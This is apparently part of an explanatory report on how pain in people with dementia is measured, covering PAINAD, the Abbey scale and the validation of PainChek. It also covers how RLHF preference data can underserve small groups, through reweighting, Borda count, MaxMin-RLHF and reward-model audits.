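| Sounds | Moaning, crying | Whimpering, groaning, crying |
| Face | Frowning, grimacing | Looking tense, frowning, grimacing |
| Body language | Rigidity, guarding a sore part | Fidgeting, rocking, guarding |
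| Breathing | Laboured or noisy breathing | – |
| Consolability | Whether anyone can comfort the person | – |
| Behaviour | – | Refusing food, greater confusion |
| Physiological change | – | Unusual pulse or temperature, sweating |
| Physical change | – | Skin tears, pressure sores, arthritis |

On PAINAD, a total of 2 or more out of 10 indicates pain, and *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults with major neurocognitive disorder* treats a score of 1 as a warning sign. On the Abbey scale, 3 to 7 means mild pain, 8 to 13 moderate and 14 to 18 severe. If a woman moans occasionally and frowns a little, a nurse might give her 1 point for each sign on either scale. Her total of 2 counts as pain on PAINAD but as no pain on the Abbey scale.

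Most of these signs can also have causes other than pain. A woman may breathe heavily because of heart failure or moan because she is frightened. A man whose hip hurts may lie still and score zero.

Patients had little say in how researchers built such scales. *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia*, a review of scales, explains that PAINAD was based on earlier scales, published research and the advice of clinicians, who then tried it on 19 patients. Researchers built PACSLAC, a checklist of 60 signs, from caregivers' memories of patients they had looked after, and no patients took part directly. A sign that caregivers had never recognised as pain was unlikely to get onto the list.

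PAINAD seems to work similarly for Black and White residents. *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents Living With Dementia* found that the scale's five items fitted together equally well in both groups. But that test would not reveal staff who gave Black residents lower scores on every item, because the items would still rise and fall together. According to the study, five signs may also be too few to capture how everyone shows pain.

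### What PainChek detects and what staff add

PainChek, an app from an Australian company of the same name, automates part of this work. In *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) introduced it as an alternative to existing pain measures, which they considered inadequate and underused. A staff member points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds. The software looks for nine small facial movements that research has linked to pain, such as tightening the eyelids, wrinkling the nose and parting the lips.

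Staff then go through a checklist of 33 other signs:

- nine of voice, such as crying or screaming
- seven of movement, such as restlessness
- seven of behaviour, such as aggression or distress
- four of activity, such as resisting care or sleeping differently
- six of the body, covering physical signs

Each sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 to 42 severe. If the software detects six of the nine facial movements and staff tick nothing, the app reports no pain. Even all nine movements alone would count only as mild pain. Most of the score still depends on what staff notice.

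### Perfect agreement with staff

Researchers usually validate such software by comparing its scores with those a person gives on an established scale. This shows whether the software can stand in for the observer, but not whether either scores the pain correctly.

Suppose 40 of 100 residents are in pain. Staff recognise pain in 25 of them, miss it in the other 15, and wrongly record it in five residents who have none. Program A reproduces the staff's judgements exactly. Program B differs only in also finding ten of the 15 residents staff missed.

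| | Staff | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in pain who are found (of 40) | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Residents wrongly recorded as in pain (of 60) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with staff | – | 100% | 90% |
| Kappa with staff | – | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Program A agrees with staff perfectly, so it misses all the pain they miss. Program B is better for residents, but it looks worse in the validation study because each time it detects pain that staff missed, that counts as an error. If a developer used staff scores as labels, training would also treat these detections as errors.

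Staff may miss residents' pain. In the English care homes, staff and residents agreed about it only slightly more often than chance. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* reviewed the signs researchers have used to detect pain and found that most depend on human observation, which it warns introduces bias.

### How PainChek has performed

Most validation studies of PainChek have used the Abbey scale as the standard. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, collected 302 paired assessments from 22 people. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, assessed 103 American nursing home residents. A different rater used each tool, without knowing the other's result. Agreement between the tools was 92.7% for no pain, 69.1% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83.3% for severe pain.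 Hoti and Hughes, who had helped to introduce the app, worked on both studies, and Mak and colleagues list them as PainChek staff.

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) is a more independent test, since none of the three researchers worked for the company. They observed 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals, at rest and after movement, and concluded that PainChek was valid and reliable. At rest, its scores correlated at 0.53 with PAINAD and 0.76 with the Abbey scale. After movement, the correlation with PAINAD rose to 0.79. One rater completed all three scales for each patient, which probably inflated these correlations.

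The scales still produced very different estimates of how many patients were in pain. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%, but only 14% of PainChek readings indicated pain. If a hospital switched from the Abbey scale to PainChek, its recorded rate of pain could fall by two-thirds even if no patient felt better. PainChek may be missing pain, or the older scales may be counting other kinds of discomfort.

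Two people using PainChek on the same patient at rest chose the same pain category 78% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Most readings were "no pain", so the two raters would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Agreement improved when the researchers left out six items, such as changes in sleep, that require a week's knowledge of the person, which hospital staff may not have.

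Sampson and colleagues call self-report the gold standard but say it was not possible in this group. That was surely true of many patients, but 24 of the 62 with a severity rating had mild or very mild dementia, and some of them could probably have answered a simple question about pain, at least on a good day.

Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, analysed 2,125,022 PainChek assessments from everyday use with 89,230 care home residents, most of them in Australia. Just over half of the residents had at least one score in the pain range. The odds of moderate or severe pain were 12 times as high when staff had ticked "distressed" as when they had not.

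That last result is partly circular, because "distressed" is one of the signs that make up the pain score. If a resident has 11 points, ticking "distressed" moves her from mild to moderate pain. Hoti and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may inflate their results. Two million assessments show that care homes can use the app on a large scale, but they don't show how often its scores match what residents feel.

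### Checking the scores against something else

One way to avoid depending on observers' opinions is to study people who have an obvious reason to be in pain. *Implementing Pain Management Approaches Among Patients With Dementia in an Acute Hospital Setting* describes a study by Natavio and colleagues in which nurses used the pain scales PAINAD and PACSLAC on 30 people with dementia 24, 48 and 72 hours after surgery. If a scale found no pain in most people the day after a hip operation, there would be good reason to doubt it. But surgical patients also receive painkillers, so a low score may be correct. Comparing scores before and after a scheduled dose would help.

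Movement is a milder version of this test. In Sampson and colleagues' study, the average PainChek score rose from 3.6 at rest to 5.3 after patients changed position or moved to a chair. We would expect this rise if moving hurts, but moving can also frighten or annoy people.

Researchers can also ask people who can still answer. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition Scale* reports that PAINAD agrees well with self-reported pain, citing two earlier publications. *Digital Approaches to Pain Assessment Across Older Adults* includes a face-reading program that researchers compared with visual analogue scales, on which people usually mark their own pain along a line. Another tool, Painimation, lets patients describe pain by choosing animations, which might suit someone who struggles with numbers.

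A developer could also use these answers as training labels, as Pierson and colleagues did. The developer would film people with mild dementia, ask each about their pain at that moment, and train the software to predict the answer from the video. But people who can answer may show pain differently from people with severe dementia. Testing the software on people with severe dementia who are recovering from surgery would give some idea of whether it works for them.

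For people who cannot answer at all, the most useful check may be whether they improve with pain relief. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found inadequate evidence on whether PAINAD registers changes in pain. Hoti and colleagues cite studies in which treating pain reduced distress and sleep problems, so behaviour can indicate pain.

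To find the pain that a tool misses, researchers would have to treat people it had scored as pain-free. Suppose 200 restless or withdrawn residents have such scores, and half receive regular paracetamol and half a placebo. Staff would still judge who had become more settled, but they could not favour either group because they would not know who was taking which. If 35 of the 100 residents on paracetamol became more settled, compared with 20 of the 100 on placebo, about 15 in every 100 probably had pain that the tool had missed.

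The true number could be higher, since paracetamol does not relieve every kind of pain. A strong opioid might relieve more, but it could also make residents drowsy, and observers can easily mistake drowsiness for comfort.

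## Reweighting preference data and training for the worst-served group

If some users rarely leave ratings, a developer can give more weight to the ratings they do leave. The developer can also train the model to improve for whichever group it serves worst. Both approaches require some information about the users who don't leave ratings.

### Weighting ratings by response rate

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, 5,000 of them with people who find its answers hard to follow.

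| | Most users | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Satisfied | 80% | 20% | 77% |
| Conversations that users rate | 2% | 0.2% | 1.91% |
| Ratings | 1,900 | 10 | 1,910 |
| Thumbs up | 1,520 | 2 | 1,522 |

The developer sees 1,522 thumbs up among 1,910 ratings, or 79.7%. True satisfaction is 77%, so the average is wrong by less than three points, and the developer can't tell from it that four-fifths of the small group are unhappy.

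Inverse response weighting corrects the average by dividing each rating by the response rate of the group it came from. A rating from most users then stands for 1/0.02 = 50 conversations, and a rating from the small group stands for 1/0.002 = 500:

weighted satisfaction = (1,520 × 50 + 2 × 500) / (1,900 × 50 + 10 × 500) = 77,000 / 100,000 = 77%

To calculate the response rates, the developer has to know which group each conversation belongs to, including the conversations that nobody rated.

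The weighted average is accurate to within about two points, but the small group's own figure is based on only ten ratings. The usual margin of error for 2 out of 10 is about 25 points either way, which would put the lower limit below zero. A formula better suited to small samples gives a range of 6% to 51%.

Large weights also give individual clicks a lot of influence. If one person in the small group presses the wrong button, the overall average moves by half a percentage point, ten times as much as it would if anyone else made the same mistake. Statisticians often cap weights for this reason, but with a cap of 100 the estimate here would be 79.4%, almost as wrong as it was without weighting.

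### When mostly contented people rate

Now suppose that 8 of the small group's 10 ratings are positive, because its satisfied members are much more likely to rate. The small group appears to be as satisfied as everyone else. Weighting gives (76,000 + 4,000) / 100,000, or 80%, the same as the unweighted figure.

The small group had 1,000 satisfying conversations, of which eight were rated, and 4,000 unsatisfying ones, of which two were rated. Those are response rates of 0.8% and 0.05%, so weights of 125 and 2,000 would recover the true satisfaction rate of 20%. But to calculate these weights, the developer would need to know how many of the users who left no rating were unhappy, which is what the weighting was supposed to find out.

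A follow-up survey can avoid this circularity even if some people refuse to take part. Suppose the developer contacts 100 randomly chosen members of the small group, 60 answer, and 15 of those are satisfied. Satisfaction among the 100 must then be between 15%, if none of the other 40 are satisfied, and 55%, if all of them are. Even 55% is well below the 80% that the ratings suggested.

Developers who learn from users' actions face a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some answers are more likely than others to prompt an action, such as copying, and that a user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it. People copy code, for example, but have little reason to copy a kind reply about a bereavement. Treating uncopied answers as disliked would train the model to be worse at comforting people.

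### Borda count

Even perfect weights only make the data resemble the whole population, in which the small group is still 5%. Suppose the same people had compared a technical answer with a plain one, and the technical answer won 80% of the comparisons made by the majority and 20% of those made by the small group. The fitted difference in reward would be 1.37 in favour of the technical answer in the raw data and 1.21 after weighting, so training would still favour the technical answer. The two answers would receive an equal reward only if the developer counted the small group as half of all users, which would go beyond correcting the data to deciding whose needs matter most.

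When there are more than two answers, ordinary preference learning combines people's choices in the same way as Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways it cannot observe. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under those conditions, training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest reward.

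Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers for how much each answer is worth to a student, assuming 80% of students are from richer families.

| Answer | Value to richer students | Value to poorer students | Average value | Borda count |
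|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 90% |
| List of deadlines | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant information | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 20% |

Information about the grant has the highest average value and the lowest Borda count. A comparison records which answer a student preferred but not by how much, so a poorer student who badly needs the grant has no more influence than a richer student who slightly prefers essay advice.

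Borda count differs from majority rule and sometimes protects a minority. Suppose 51 people prefer A to B to C, and 49 prefer B to C to A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count, at 74.5% of the maximum score against 51% for A, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as favouring broad acceptability. Critics object that the rule also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

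The outcome also depends on which answers the raters see. If the language model had never written C, A would have won by 51 to 49. Halpern and colleagues explain that many near-copies of one answer can distort the rewards in the same way, and describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

### How strongly people prefer an answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. If each person makes one comparison and the result is a tie, the developer cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or half the people strongly prefer each answer.

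Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish such populations, under fairly mild conditions. For example, people who answer the same question twice will often change their choice if they are indifferent, and usually repeat it if they have a strong preference. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more about a small group by asking 500 people two questions each than by asking 1,000 people one.

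The survey also mentions response time as a clue to how strongly someone prefers an answer. Using it would be risky for many of the people whose reports already receive too little weight. Someone reading in a second language may take a long time to choose an answer she strongly prefers, and software that treats slowness as indifference would discount her choice.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Instead of changing the weights, a developer can change what training tries to maximise. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training a language model for the group with the lowest expected reward:

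choose the model that maximises: (lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance term is standard in RLHF and keeps the model from changing too much, with β setting its strength. The method does not require anyone to state which group they belong to:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
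3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Train the language model in small steps, each time improving its answers for the group whose expected reward is currently lowest.

In the college example, always giving essay advice is worth 6 to richer students and 1 to poorer ones, while always describing the grant is worth 4 to richer students and 10 to poorer ones. To make the result as good as possible for whichever group does worse, the model would describe the grant about 45% of the time and give essay advice otherwise, which is worth about 5.1 to each group. A single answer that covered both subjects might be better still, and the method could reward it if the language model wrote one.

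Chakraborty and colleagues first studied the problem in film reviews written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

They then used GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the first group fell to 42%. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so the model favoured the answer the minority had rejected more often than not.

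Language models trained with the new method beat the original model in 55% to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. Models trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one data did so in 45% to 46%. The majority's results were similar under both methods. The new method appears to have learned its groups from 60 simulated users split evenly between majority and minority, so this comparison gives it an unfair advantage. Against ordinary RLHF on evenly split data, its advantage for the minority ranged from two to eight points, some of which may be chance because there were only 50 test questions. The test also does not show whether the method can find a group that makes up 5% of users.

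Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that unlabelled users cannot be sorted into groups by their choices if each provides only one comparison. In the worked example, the small group's ten ratings may come from ten different people.

### Costs to other users and noisy groups

Maximising the lowest reward can greatly reduce the reward for everyone else. Suppose 1% of users have a reward of 2.0 and the rest have 8.0. Under this method, a change that raised the 2.0 to 2.1 and lowered the 8.0 to 3.0 would count as an improvement, although the average would fall from 7.9 to 3.0. Few people would consider that fair. A developer could instead maximise the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum, which protects small groups without giving them unlimited priority.

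Groups' rewards are also harder to compare than the formula suggests, because preference data determine only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 10 to every score for the poorer students would change none of their predicted choices, but richer students would then always have the lowest reward, and the method would give everyone essay advice. The developer has to choose a common zero, such as by setting the average reward of the original model's answers to zero for every group. Even then, one group may seem harder to please only because its members express strong preferences more readily.

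Small groups with unreliable data can also be singled out by chance. Suppose a developer has ten ratings from each of 20 groups, all of them 70% satisfied. There is a 62% chance that at least one group will appear to be 40% satisfied or worse. Training would then concentrate on a group with no special problem, and next month it might be a different group. A group of people who click at random would keep diverting training, because no answer could consistently please them.

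Before training to raise the lowest group's score, the developer should check that score with new ratings from the same group. Pooling several months of data would also help. The developer can do both without ignoring small groups, and should act on a large gap that reappears in new data even if its exact size is uncertain.

### Average usefulness and the worst-served group

Defenders of ordinary RLHF can point to good average results across users as a whole. Researchers measure these results with distortion, which is the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the usefulness they could have had.

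Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion of 1 when each user makes one comparison. They assumed that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each with their own preferences. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because someone who almost always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or vastly better, reveals little about how much the difference matters to her. Gölz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF could do far worse than the best possible method.

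In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced those very bad results to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the model writes before RLHF. A version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when there is no mismatch, and the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a good reason to collect comparisons on the model's own answers and not to abandon RLHF just because users disagree.

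However, this result is about the average, which can be good even when a small group is served very badly. In the college example, always giving essay advice has a distortion of 5.2/5.0, or 1.04, which looks excellent. For the poorer students alone, the distortion is 10, because the best answer is worth 10 to them and they receive one worth 1.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot that remembers its users can give them different answers instead of one compromise for everyone. If the college chatbot gave grant information to poorer students and essay advice to richer ones, the average value would rise to 6.8.

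Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for doing this when groups overlap, as they usually do. For example, a user can be both over 80 and a second-language speaker. The method compares each group's results with those of the best single policy for that group, so it doesn't have to compare raw scores between groups.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The groups included people in a particular age range, coffee experts and people who worked from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random, and 1.28 with a standard method that served everyone the same mix of coffees. The standard method improved the average result for the population but worsened it for several groups,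 so its worst-served group would have been better off with no training.

The method requires information about which groups a user belongs to, both in training and when the model answers them. It also needs more data as the smallest group shrinks. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of raters requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to work without group labels. Their method, PA-RLHF, clusters raters by the wording and length of the answers they prefer, then trains a separate reward model for each cluster. They tested it on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with PA-RLHF, and it improved for all three groups.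 The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The result supports separating conflicting preferences but is not strong evidence about minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, yet they assigned 20 raters to each. The single reward model was also a weak baseline, since guessing would have been right about half the time. With a quarter of the raters held back for testing, each group had only about 80 test comparisons, so the remaining gap of 9.6 points could be partly chance. The researchers did not then train a language model.

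### Audits and repairs of reward models

Developers can check a finished reward model by comparing its choices with those of people from different groups. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this for nine reward models in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, using the scores in PRISM, whose more than 1,500 participants also described themselves. For each trait, the researchers calculated how often each model agreed with each group and reported the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

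The differences by age ranged from 1.0 to 5.4 percentage points and were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. The differences by English proficiency were larger, from 4.2 to 11.1 points, but significant for only four models. This pattern would make sense if few participants had weak English, since a small group's agreement rate is uncertain and can look extreme by chance. An auditor who dismissed the non-significant gaps could miss a real problem because the dataset included too few of the people affected.

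Other audits also found differences. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested eight leading reward models and found significant differences between demographic groups in all of them, although the two that did best on a general test were among the fairer ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) covers disability, but one of its categories, "people with cognitive disabilities or mental illness", is too broad to show how a reward model treats people with dementia.

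Li and colleagues also tried to repair two reward models. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then retrained the reward models to score the different groups' answers equally, with a penalty for changing too much. The average disparity fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. The retraining also lowered the models' scores on general tests by about 8%.

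A reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally but be useless, which is why the method needs the penalty. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the models had served poorly but may have fallen for some they had served well, so the gap may have narrowed partly because some groups are now served worse. The repair also relies on a language model to predict what an older person would say, so, as with the simulated dementia patients, a stereotype in those predictions could enter the training data.

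### Absent groups and unknown membership

None of the methods in this section can show what a group wants if it gives no feedback. If nobody in a care home ever rates an answer, there are no ratings to weight. MaxMin-RLHF does not help the residents either, because it compares only groups identified in the preference data. The overall figures may look fair because they leave out the people with the worst experience.

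A group can also be present in the data but impossible to identify. Few users will tell a chatbot company that they have dementia, and some do not know they have it. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness rules into the training of the reward model, and takes people's traits from labels or from software that infers them. Inferring a diagnosis from someone's messages is intrusive, and the errors would also hide the group's low satisfaction. If software correctly classified 90% of the small group in the worked example and 90% of everyone else, it would flag 4,500 conversations from the small group and 9,500 from other users. Satisfaction across all the flagged conversations would be 61%, three times the small group's true figure.

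A less intrusive approach is to look for disagreement without asking who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people value the answer differently for some reason missing from the data. In a test where half the comparisons came from raters who judged helpfulness and half from raters who judged harmlessness, the method detected this hidden difference. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

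That difference divided the data in half. A group that supplied 10 of 1,910 ratings and differed in opinion by the same amount would add only about one forty-eighth as much variation, and could easily go unnoticed. The method also does not identify who is on each side. Someone would still have to read the disputed answers and talk to users to find out whether the disagreement was about taste or about a need.

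Developers can often group people by what they need instead of by diagnosis. A user could ask for short answers, plain words or repeated explanations without saying why, and the same setting might help a child, a second-language speaker and someone with memory loss. Brodkey and colleagues' method allows these groups to overlap. Some people who would benefit will never find the setting, so the chatbot could offer it at the start of a conversation. A carer could also help set it up if the user agrees.

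### Recruiting the missing people

The most reliable way to get the missing feedback is to recruit members of the small group and ask them. To estimate the group's satisfaction to within five points, the developer in the worked example needs about 250 randomly chosen people. Collecting 250 voluntary ratings at ten a month would take 25 months, and the people who volunteered might still be the satisfied ones.

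Recruited participants also make weighting safer. If 250 people represent the small group's 5,000 conversations, each stands for 20 conversations instead of 500. A mistaken click then moves the overall average by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.5.

PRISM, the dataset Li and colleagues used for their audit, shows the value of broad recruitment. Its participants came from around the world and reported their age, education, English proficiency and other traits. They also rated how much they valued qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. People under 24 and over 55 were among the groups whose stated preferences differed most from the others', so a dataset dominated by people in their thirties would have missed some of these differences.

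But Li and colleagues acknowledge that even PRISM may include too many English speakers and people who are comfortable online. Even a sample of 1,500 adults recruited over the internet will include few people with advanced dementia and no nine-year-olds, so a developer who needs their views has to work with care homes, families or schools.

This costs much more per answer than an online survey. If each session took 36 minutes of other people's time, as with the Speaking Memories robot, 250 sessions would take 150 hours. Travel, consent procedures and payment for participants would add to the cost. The developer would probably have to repeat some of the work after a major change to the product.

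Some researchers think broad representation is impractical. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues estimate that companies collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples of feedback, while true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million. They also warn that a more varied group of raters makes the data noisier, and that the usual ways of controlling noise pull the model back towards the majority.

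The warning about noise is plausible, but the larger figure should not deter a developer, because representing the values of the whole world is a much bigger task than finding out whether a chatbot works for one neglected group. Their definition of representativeness is also based on average value across the population, so a system could meet it while failing 5% of users. A developer who can afford 250 interviews would learn more about that 5% by interviewing only them than by interviewing 250 randomly chosen users, of whom only about 12 would belong to the group.
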